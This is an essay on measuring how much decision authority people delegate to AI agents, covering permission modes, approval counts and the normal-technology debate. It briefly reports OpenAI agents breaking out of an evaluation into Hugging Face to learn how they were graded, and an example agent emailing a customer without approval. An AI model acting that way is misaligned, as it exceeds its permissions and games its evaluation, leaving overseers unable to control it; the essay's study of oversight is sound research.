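# Measuring how much decision authority is delegated to autonomous AI

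## Agents, delegated authority and the normal-technology view

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot without tools only produces text, which changes nothing else until a person acts on it. Introducing their paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of agents that make purchases, write code, send emails or handle a customer on someone's behalf.

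Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much it may do before it must ask. Some people approve every step, while others let the agent run and review the result afterwards. Some companies write rules about which steps need a human's consent. Researchers and the companies that build agents have begun to measure what limits people set and how fast those limits change. These measurements are relevant to a larger disagreement about whether people will hand authority to machines slowly and based on evidence, or as soon as a rival does.

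### How an agent works

For example, a developer at an online shop might notice that invoice totals are sometimes a cent off and ask a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program that connects the model to tools. The program passes the model the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model produces a line in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search of the shop's files for the word "total". The program runs the search, adds the results to the text so far, and passes the longer text back to the model.

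The model next writes a line that opens the file with the rounding code, then one that edits the file, and then one that runs the shop's tests. Two tests fail, and the error messages are added to the text. The model makes a second edit, and this time the tests pass. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool.

Each use of a tool is a tool call, the smallest unit that most studies of agents count. The invoice job might take a dozen of them, and their consequences differ greatly. A search changes nothing and the developer can undo an edit, but a call that puts the new code on the live shop affects customers at once.

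When a model requests a tool call, the program running the agent can execute it immediately, show it to the developer for approval first, or refuse it. Somebody chooses which of these happens through a setting or a rule, and can change that choice without changing the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases a measure on this. Its method scores the code that runs an agent for impact and oversight, without having to run the agent on a task. This code shows what an agent is free to do, but not whether the developer who clicks "approve" has read the request.

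### Capability, work and authority

Delegated authority is what a system may decide without approval. People who talk about agents often confuse it with what the system can do or what work it has been given.

In the invoice case, the model may well be capable of rewriting the whole billing system, but its task is to fix one rounding error. Its authority is whatever the settings allow. Perhaps it can edit code and run tests without asking, but needs approval before anything leaves the developer's machine and has no access to the live shop. If the developer swaps in a stronger model next month, capability rises but authority stays the same. If the developer instead gets tired of the approval prompts and switches them off, the same model has much more authority.

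Very simple machines can hold a lot of authority. An automatic circuit breaker on a stock exchange has almost none of the capability that AI researchers care about, but it can halt trading across a market when prices move past a threshold.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by the developer and need not follow from greater capability. The scales that rank agents by the role left to the human start from this idea. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that autonomy and capability diverge in practice. The company, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, described a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in real use. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, and whether the models could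 handle more is open to dispute. Still, the finding makes sense only if capability and exercised autonomy are separate quantities.

It is easy to mistake doing a large share of the work for having a large share of the authority. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe knowledge work as a sandwich with the layers "decide", "execute" and "deliver", and argue that AI compresses only the middle one. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan tells Yascha Mounk that deciding means working out which problem is worth solving and how to design the solution. Delivering means checking the code, fitting it into a customer's systems, maintaining it and answering for it. He says AI already writes most code, and people still do the rest. If he is right, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its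 authority. However, executing also involves some deciding, because whoever writes the code makes many small choices that the request didn't specify.

Even a written limit on an agent's authority may not describe what the agent can do. Madhuri Chandoor, founder of the vendor PromptHalo, gives the example of refunds in The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100 without approval but sets no limit on the total. The agent could split a $400 refund into four requests and pay out the full amount without anyone's approval, while following the rule at every tool call.

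### The normal-technology thesis

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor give a general account of how societies adopt AI. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which doesn't mean minor. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. Measurements can bear on the description and the prediction, but measuring whether people follow the prescription wouldn't show whether it is good advice.

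Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new AI methods may arrive quickly but matter only once someone has built products on them and people and firms have changed how they work. They expect this to take decades, and to go slowest where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work they had compiled about 50 applications used to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most ran on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They see safety as a major reason, because testers struggle to foresee how a complex model will behave in every setting where people might use it.

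Their example is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the sepsis. I think the example is mixed evidence about the hospitals' caution. They were using the tool before its weakness was known, but it could be said in their defense that the tool raised alerts and left treatment to physicians.

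Narayanan and Kapoor argue against requiring a human to approve every action. Such a rule, they say, gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the human approves actions without really checking them or a less safe product wins the market. They prefer methods between full trust and constant checking. Auditors examine a system before and during use, and monitoring brings in a person when the system departs from what its operators expected. Under the principle of least privilege, a system can access only what its task needs, and designers make actions reversible where they can. Taken alone, a fall in the share of actions that humans approve beforehand is therefore no evidence against the normal-technology thesis, since it does not show what replaced the approval.

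The forces that are supposed to keep people in charge of AI are mostly ordinary. Firms lose money on systems that make errors, regulators can revoke licences, and courts can award damages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to medicine. An American Medical Association survey found that a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from going further and handing over the decision. These checks are outside the AI system, so improving the model does not remove them.

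For delegated authority the key step comes in the 2025 essay's discussion of misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against the intent of their developer or user. Long before an organisation gives a system access to consequential decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the system will have had to perform reliably where less is at stake. They call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". It is a prediction about order: first evidence of reliability, then authority. If it holds, agents should gain freedom first in work that is cheap to undo, and people should take some of it back after failures. Wide authority over costly and irreversible actions, on thin evidence, would count against it. (Telling such a pattern apart from ordinary growth takes more specific tests of institutional caution.)

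The prediction needs something to count as evidence, but Rabanser and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the AI industry had no good tools for measuring the reliability of agents, or even a good definition of it. Their group then tried to supply such tools. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* reports tests of 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using twelve reliability metrics and more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents behaved inconsistently from run to run, failed when their inputs changed slightly and could not predict when they were likely to fail. Anyone who gave an agent more authority before such measurements existed was probably relying on their own experience with it. That experience may be decent evidence for a developer who has watched an agent fix hundreds of small bugs, but it is poor evidence about rare, expensive failures.

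### The expectation that competition wins

The opposing expectation is that people will hand over control before the evidence is in, because they would lose too much by waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this themselves in the 2025 essay's discussion of arms races, in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight and the riskier ones drive out the safer ones. Even careful managers who think their agent should ask before each payment may drop that rule to keep up with a rival whose agent doesn't ask.

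Mounk made a related point in his interview. He granted that companies today want a person to blame for an outage, but said new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and replace more of that human judgement. If such companies were also cheaper to run, older ones would be under pressure to copy them. In the later *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that economic incentives contribute to the field's bias towards full automation, along with the culture of computer science.

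Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are old and that regulation can end them. In the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, companies cut corners on safety while others bore the consequences, and stopped once regulation made the companies bear them. They point out that among self-driving car firms, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They exclude military AI from the argument and treat social media as a counterexample. The harms that people attribute to a content feed are much harder to trace to their source than a car crash, so the company that runs the feed is under less pressure to change it.

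Much of the dispute is about who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. If a developer's agent deletes the company's own database, the developer learns about it quickly and bears the loss. But if the agent adds a subtle security flaw to widely used software, strangers bear the loss and the developer may never hear of it. The normal-technology view looks stronger in the first case. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that regulation would struggle if adoption were too fast for regulators to respond in time. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate as a key metric to watch.

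### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

Kapoor and Narayanan's position on control has shifted. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it did not seem particularly hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, rejects that optimism and calls technical progress on alignment urgent. Then, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with capability only if people invest in it. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern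 themselves.

They also admit that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. Nobody had given the agents permission to attack anything, so the break-in was not, strictly speaking, delegation. But the thesis relies on organisations to limit an agent's access until it has earned more, and a leading developer had failed to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan still think that events support them on another point: the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. Narayanan had said that July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the whole framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through AI systems that improve themselves.

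In 2026 agents are common in software and less established elsewhere. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport informally surveyed more than 300 developers, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes only early use in healthcare, cybersecurity and finance. The Next Web reported an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives in which 11% felt fully prepared to deploy agents.

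## What counts as one autonomous action

Measuring how often agents act without approval requires a rule for which actions to count. Existing definitions don't provide one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* uses "decision autonomy", a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight, but oversight could mean approving every step or briefly reviewing a log afterwards. Anthropic uses the word "autonomy" informally in its usage study and does not attempt to define it precisely. For counting purposes, an action is autonomous if the agent selects it and carries it out without a human first approving that particular action.

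### Four questions about a tool call

Whether a tool call counts as one autonomous action depends on who started it, who selected it, whether it took effect outside a test environment, and whether a human consented to it beforehand.

A person, a timer or another agent may have started the work. Which one it was matters mainly because a person's request may already approve the action. A developer who types "email Dana the attached invoice" has approved that email, but if the developer types "sort out Dana's complaint" and the agent decides to email her, nobody has approved the email.

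An agent selects an action if its model picks the tool and the inputs. If a programmer fixed both in advance, the programmer selected the action. When an agent pays a fake supplier in a simulation, the action does not take effect because no money moves. The payment is evidence of how the agent would act, but not of what people have authorized it to do.

Consent causes most of the confusion, because people can control an agent at several points. Prior approval is consent to one particular action before it takes effect, as when the developer sees a command and clicks "yes". Standing permission is advance consent to a whole class of actions, through a setting, a rule or an approved plan. Someone with the power to interrupt can stop the agent while it works, and later review lets a person reject or undo the finished product. Only prior approval keeps an action from being autonomous, though the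 other controls may make it authorised, or easier to stop or repair.

A standing permission can have strict limits. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that runs measurements on quantum devices. The operator first runs the setup and safety code, then grants autonomy with a set phrase. The agent can then execute the code it writes, but it may not change a safety limit, and if it has any concern about the device or the equipment, it must stop until the operator grants autonomy again. Every measurement it makes after the grant is still autonomous. *HERA* counts any message the operator sends after the grant, however minor, as an intervention, so the data separate the permission from later interruptions.

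The power to interrupt is hard to count because it leaves no trace unless someone uses it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. For example, a developer who is at lunch won't press it. Later review works only on things people can undo, so the developer can revert a bad edit the next morning but can't unsend an email.

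Some published measures mix these controls. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, includes a "human intervention rate" that counts manual approvals, rollbacks and other corrections together, per task or per step. If a team replaced each prior approval with a later rollback, its rate would stay the same. The compendium also reproduces an OECD scale that separates systems that act only if a human approves from systems that act unless a human steps in. An edit under standing permission fits neither description well, since the human approved that whole class of edits earlier and may not be watching now.

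### Hard cases

Suppose the shop's server runs a script every night that copies the customer database to a backup disk. No human approves the copy, but it isn't an autonomous action, because a programmer chose every step when writing the script. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow by its loop, in which the agent gathers context, acts and observes the outcome. If the nightly timer instead starts an agent that reads the server's logs and decides to restart a service, the restart is autonomous. People use agents in roughly this way. Automated health checks on computer systems were among the groups of tool calls that Anthropic scored highest for autonomy.

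Always-allow lists are trickier because one click can approve the command on the screen and also grant standing permission for later commands of the same type. Claude Code offers this option at permission prompts as "Yes, and don't ask again". The command on the screen is not autonomous, but later commands that match the rule are. According to Anthropic's log reference for Claude Code, interactive sessions record the click under a label for the user's choice and later matches under "config". In non-interactive sessions, however, both get the same label, so a simple count of labels would include autonomous commands among the human approvals.

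Permissions also vary in how much consent they reflect. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that authority cannot legitimately come from default settings or from broad acceptance of a platform's terms. Users must be able to decide what they delegate, set limits such as spending thresholds, and withdraw permission. By this standard, a rule that lets an agent run its tests is a reasonable authorisation, but one that lets it run any command is a poor one, because the person who set it can't have had most of those commands in mind.

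An approved plan raises the same problem. The developer might approve a plan of five steps, which the agent then carries out in a hundred tool calls. The agent chose those calls, so they count as a hundred autonomous actions under one standing permission. A plan could in principle list every command exactly, and approving it would then amount to approving each command in advance. But a step like "upload the fix when the tests pass" leaves the agent to choose what goes into the upload.

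Sometimes a second AI system approves the agent's requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper on autonomy levels defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and allows the "user" to be another AI agent. Under that definition, a company could replace all its human approvers with AI ones and measured autonomy would not change. A measure of how much authority people have handed over should rise in that case, so approval by an AI should not count as human consent. The AI reviewer may still catch more bad actions than a tired human would, so its decisions should be reported separately. Claude Code's log has a separate label for decisions by a "hook", a check that the user installs, but the label is the same whether the hook is a fixed script or an agent.

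When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the handover is one tool call. If the sub-agent then makes twenty calls of its own, the total is twenty-one, and a human who approved the handover has approved only one of them. Researchers can count the sub-agent's calls in Claude Code's traces, which nest them under the parent call, but these calls are easy to miss elsewhere. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* notes that one agent may talk to the human while many sub-agents run without direct human input. It scored ten applications and describes two in which one sub-agent had a human in the loop but the sub-agents that executed the work did not. Someone who checked only whether a human was present would have classified both applications as supervised.

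A simulated trade is not an autonomous action, because it has no effect outside the simulation. But it can be hard to tell whether a trade was simulated. Anthropic found agents trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but couldn't determine whether any of the trades went through. Such calls need a separate category, "effect unknown". Actions can also have real effects when the environment is labelled an evaluation. OpenAI's agents, for example, actually broke into Hugging Face during one.

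People also click "approve" without reading. The action then has formal prior approval, but approval is effective only if the person would notice and stop a bad action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent whose approvals are a formality as more autonomous than its policy states. A log of clicks doesn't show which approvals were effective, so a count of autonomous actions based on it is a minimum.

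### One session with several answers

Suppose the developer at the online shop gives the agent a larger job, which is to change how invoices display sales tax. The agent makes 50 tool calls:

- 30 file reads and 12 file edits, under a standing permission for the project folder
- 5 local commands, such as running the tests, which the developer approves one by one
- 2 uploads of code to the company's shared repository, as part of a plan that the developer approved at the start
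- 1 email to a customer who had complained about the old display

Nobody approved the email. A settings file that came with the project allowed the mail tool, and the developer had never opened that file.

Under a strict rule, an action counts as approved only if someone approved it individually beforehand. The developer approved 5 of the 50 calls this way, so the other 45 (90%) count as autonomous. Under a broad rule, standing permissions and approved plans also count as approval, so only the email, 1 call in 50 (2%), counts as autonomous.

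The share of unapproved actions also depends on which actions are counted. A researcher might drop the 30 file reads because they change nothing. Of the remaining 20 calls, 15 (75%) lacked prior approval. Counting only effects outside the developer's own workspace leaves the two uploads and the email, and 1 of those 3 is unapproved on the broad rule. Counting only irreversible actions leaves just the email, because the repository keeps old versions of the code, and the unapproved share is then 100% on either rule.

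| Calls counted | Number | Unapproved, strict rule | Unapproved, broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 50 | 45 (90%) | 1 (2%) |
| Without file reads | 20 | 15 (75%) | 1 (5%) |
| Effects outside the workspace | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) |
| Irreversible actions | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

All of these figures correctly describe the same session, so a company that wanted to look careful could publish the 2%, and a critic could publish the 90%.

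Even the 2% depends on a judgement about the email. It falls to zero if the unread settings file counts as a standing permission, though Mateescu's condition on default settings would rule that out. The strict share rises from 90% to 100% if the developer clicked through the five commands without reading them, because then nobody effectively approved any action individually.

Excluding tool calls that only read data can also leave out risky ones. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Counting only action tools seems a sensible way to filter out calls that change nothing, but it would miss the retrieval of patients' medical records, a perception task that was one of the riskier groups of tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The action category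 is also very broad, since it includes editing files, sending emails and steering drones.

Logs often can't support all of these calculations. In the format Anthropic describes for Claude Code, the five commands would have the label for a one-time "yes". The reads, edits and email would be labeled "config", as would the uploads if approving the plan had switched the session to a more permissive mode. That label covers project settings, personal allow rules, company policy, the current permission mode, permissions granted earlier in the session and tools that Claude Code treats as inherently safe, and the log does not record which of them applied. So a researcher with this log could compute the 90% but not the 2%. The logs of Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, use the same labels.

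### Calls, turns, sessions, decisions and outcomes

The tool call is only one possible unit. Programs record tool calls automatically, and a tool call means roughly the same thing in any agent, so Anthropic chose this unit for customers whose systems it can't see into. But counting tool calls gives looking at a file the same weight as emailing a customer.

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Turns are good for measuring how long an agent works without human input, but one turn can contain many actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. Claude Code can also start a turn on its own, and the log still records a prompt event for it.

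Counting by session can reverse the result. Anthropic's usage study reports how often users let a session run with full auto-approval. The sales tax session would not count as one of these because the developer approved five commands by hand, even though 90% of its calls ran without prior approval.

Decisions are closer to what people mean by authority. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude, and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A decision to keep tax rates in a separate table might take one edit or nine, but this method would count it once either way. However, a person or a model must judge which decisions are meaningful. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests dividing the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions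 in a workflow. This keeps file reads out of the denominator but also requires judgment, and two researchers could easily disagree about which decisions are consequential.

An outcome is a finished result, such as a corrected invoice or a completed purchase. It is the natural unit for later review because reviewers usually look at the result. But counting only outcomes leaves out the steps the agent took. If the outcome is recorded as "tax display fixed", the data won't include the email to the customer.

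The choice of unit matters most when a study compares different kinds of work, because coding takes many small steps. Suppose the shop's agents do the sales tax job and ten refunds in one day. Each refund takes two calls, one to look up the order and one to pay, and an employee approves both. Coding then accounts for 50 of the 70 calls (71%) but only one of the eleven tasks. On the strict rule, 45 of the 70 calls are autonomous, or 64%. If every task counts equally, the average autonomous share is 0.9 divided by 11, or about 8%. A reader who saw only the 64% figure might conclude that the shop lets its agents act alone most of the time, even though it checks every payment.

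Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own sample, which it drew by tool call. Work with many sequential calls, such as repeated file edits, is overrepresented, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the total. Stein compares several studies and finds that the share for computer and mathematical work was 58% of the text that models processed through the OpenRouter service, and 30% of queries to Perplexity's Comet browser agent. Among the world's workers it is 1.8%. These figures come from different products with different users, so the unit explains only part of the gap. Stein's own data offer a closer comparison. Of the public tools in his collection, 66% belong to this kind of work, but they account for 92% of downloads. (He had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers that provide the tools, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool.)

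Counting by task or by approval doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* asks whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. The paper suggests that the answer might depend on which kinds of action need human approval. A useful measure therefore has to account for what is at stake.

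### Weighting actions by their stakes

One way to do this is to give each action a weight, w, for how much is at stake, and a value u, which is 1 if the action was unapproved and 0 if a human approved it. The weighted share is then

sum(w·u) / sum(w)

where both sums run over all the actions. Suppose that in the sales tax session a read has weight 0, an edit or a local command 1, an upload 10 and the email 50. The total weight is 12 + 5 + 20 + 50 = 87. On the broad rule only the email is unapproved, so the share is 50/87, or 57%. The plain count gave 2%.

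Now suppose that an upload has weight 20 and the email 5. The total is 12 + 5 + 40 + 5 = 62, and the share is 5/62, or 8%. Nothing about the session has changed. A shop owner might prefer these weights, because bad code could stop sales for a day. A customer whose details were in the email might prefer the earlier ones. They could agree on every fact about the session and still disagree about w, since they stand to lose different things. (On the strict rule the choice matters much less here. The share is 94% with the earlier weights and 92% with the later ones.)

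Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to giving every call a weight of 1. Each row of the table above is a weighted share. Dropping the reads gives them a weight of 0, and looking only at irreversible actions gives everything else a weight of 0. Equal weights also mean that rare actions have little effect on the autonomous share. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. If humans had approved all of those calls and then stopped doing so, the unweighted autonomous share would rise by less than one percentage point.

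Existing risk scores don't provide a neutral w either. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, where 1 means no consequences if something goes wrong. The company treats these scores as comparative rather than precise, but a weighted sum only makes sense if a 10 is ten times as bad as a 1. The sum would also give the 30 harmless reads, at 1 each, the same total weight as three actions rated 10.

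Stein estimates stakes with a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image and finances. The survey rates whole occupations from 0 to 100, so even a trivial action gets a high weight if the tool belongs to a high-stakes occupation. Medium stakes begin at 50, so no action can count for more than twice as much as a medium one. Amounts of money would work better for payments, because a $10,000 transfer can then weigh a thousand times as much as a $10 one. But someone would still have to decide how many dollars a leaked medical record is worth, and whether a small chance of a large loss should weigh more than its average cost.

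Some researchers combine several measures into a single figure. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) rates an agent's initiative and its control over decisions separately from 0 to 1, then merges the two ratings into one autonomy score. This makes systems easy to compare, but a rise in the score doesn't show whether the agent has begun to take more initiative or people have given up more decisions.

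*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) keeps its measures separate. One is the false-autonomy rate, the fraction of unauthorised actions that the agent carries out without first referring them to a human. In the sales tax session, the only unauthorised action was the email, and the agent sent it, so the rate is 100%. Another measure is the human time spent per authorised action. If the developer spent three seconds on each command and a minute on the plan, that is 75 seconds for 49 authorised actions, or about 1.5 seconds each. These two measures show that the developer spent very little time on approvals and that the agent exceeded its authority, which the 90% and 2% figures do not show.

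Publishing several shares together also makes it easier to see what has changed over time. If the developer puts the five local commands on the always-allow list next month, the strict share of all calls rises from 90% to 100%, while the share of irreversible actions without approval does not change. If the agent instead sends a second unapproved email, the strict share barely changes, from 45 in 50 to 46 in 51, but under the broad rule the unapproved share of effects outside the workspace rises from one in three to one in two. If a company also published the number of calls in each group and the type of consent behind them, the shop owner and the customer could each apply their own weights.

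## How often agents act without prior approval

Users and vendors can both change the settings that determine when an agent must ask for approval. Published figures on prior approval therefore combine the choices users made with those vendors made for them.

### Permission settings

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the settings of Claude Code. Manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In "accept edits" mode, the agent can edit files in the project folder without approval, and can run simple commands there that copy, move or delete files. Plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Bypass mode removes almost all approval prompts.

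Always-allow rules apply in addition to a mode. For the command "npm test", for example, Claude Code offers the rule "npm test *". The asterisk extends the permission to variants of the command, and Anthropic notes that the rule also applies to future sessions.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, as of May 2026, network access is off by default and a sandbox enforced by the operating system usually confines the agent to the current project. A separate policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says users can have a reviewer agent handle requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Users can also set the policy to "never", in which case the agent makes no requests. An agent that never asks but can't leave the project folder may well have less authority than one that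 asks occasionally and can use the internet, even though a count of unapproved actions would rank it higher.

Cursor's *Run modes* describes three modes for the agent built into the Cursor code editor: Auto-review, Allowlist and Run Everything. Under Auto-review, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, and other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible. The rest go to a classifier, which can allow them, make the agent try something else or ask the user.

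Coding agents can also operate a web browser through tools, and the same settings then apply. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a security test in which the firm Trajectory Labs connected Claude Code and Codex to Chrome, where opening a web page was a tool call like any other. The firm ran the agents with a model reviewing their actions and with no prompts.

| Setting | What runs without a human's approval | Examples |
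|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Little beyond reading files | Manual mode in Claude Code |
| Accept edits | Also file changes inside the project folder | "Accept edits" in Claude Code |
| Always-allow rules | Anything that matches a saved rule | "Don't ask again" in Claude Code, Allowlist in Cursor |
| Approval by a model | Whatever the reviewing model lets through | Auto mode in Claude Code, Auto-review in Codex and Cursor |
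| No prompts | Nearly everything | Bypass mode in Claude Code, Run Everything in Cursor |

### Changed defaults

The defaults of two of these products loosened during 2026. At the start of the year, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March as an opt-in preview. From August 14, auto mode was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default might get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported that auto mode stayed optional at first for enterprise customers and on cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, to give administrators time to evaluate it. A later version of Claude Code ended that exception for interactive sessions in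 the terminal and VS Code.

Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* presented the new mode as a way to work longer with fewer approval prompts. By June 23, the documentation called it the default, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). The same revision warned that allowlists and the classifier are best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

Cursor's users could also change the setting without meaning to. Someone using a July 2026 version complained on the company's forum that the Allowlist setting kept reverting to Auto-review. A reply in the thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, explained that the card for approving a command includes a checkbox, "Enable Auto-review", which is ticked by default. Anyone who clicks "Run" without unticking it switches to Auto-review, and a classifier handles approvals from then on.

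A few rules became stricter or stayed strict. Non-interactive runs of Claude Code with no mode set could sometimes start in auto mode. They now start in Manual, and the program denies calls that need approval unless a rule or another approval mechanism allows them. Sessions also start in Manual for organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. A settings file inside a project can't put a session into auto or bypass mode, so downloading someone else's code doesn't turn off approval prompts that way.

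A changed default can alter the measures from the previous section even if the user does nothing. In the sales tax session, the developer approved five local commands one by one. If the session had started in auto mode, the classifier would have decided on those five, and the share of autonomous actions under the strict rule would have risen from 90% to 100%. Under the broad rule, the result depends on whether a default the user didn't choose counts as standing permission. Under Mateescu's condition it does not, so six of the 50 calls would have lacked approval instead of one, and the share would have risen from 2% to 12%.

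The session did not necessarily become more dangerous. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic defends the change on the grounds that its classifier blocked more dangerous commands than human testers did, and that developers approve 97% of prompts anyway. For someone who used to work in bypass mode, auto mode adds a check. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a refusal by the classifier. The share of actions that a human approved in advance is zero in both modes, so this measure can't detect any improvement from bypass mode to auto mode.

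Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The new default may therefore reduce both the questions an agent asks on its own and the prompts the program requires.

### The February 2026 study of Claude Code

Anthropic's usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, predates these changes. It draws on whole sessions in Claude Code and on individual tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves, and they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

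In Claude Code, full auto-approval lets the agent run without any manual approval. Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic takes the two results together to mean that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users still oversee the agent, and a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion about blanket approval through different reasoning, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

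### Whether monitoring replaces approval

The rise in interruptions is evidence that some experienced users are paying attention, but weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful action. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases the user had received enough help to carry on alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have been made for that purpose.

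The interruption rate may also have risen partly because users who switch off approval prompts can no longer refuse a bad command at the prompt. Interrupting is then their only way to object during the work, so they could interrupt more often while watching less closely than before. Anthropic mentions two other possibilities in its notes: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the old default pushed new users towards approving each step. The study's main results plot auto-approval and interruption separately, so they can't show whether the users who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. Interruption rates for fully auto-approved sessions would help answer this.

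Anthropic's figures on its own staff don't fit the monitoring account neatly. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among these very experienced users fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that they had some reason to intervene less. The figures count interventions per session rather than interruptions per turn, so they and the per-turn result can both be correct.

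On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of these stops, and 11% were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. These requests let the user refuse an action, but they depend on the model to detect when it should ask.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measured supervision differently, as the share of a turn's time in which a human was active. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, used Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026. Humans were active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of turns in the bottom nine tenths by length, and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. The contrast partly follows from how Jellyfish defines a turn. A turn ends when the human next types something, so it can hardly become very long if the human keeps typing. The figures also don't measure approvals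 or show whether a developer was silently watching the screen.

### Experience and calendar time

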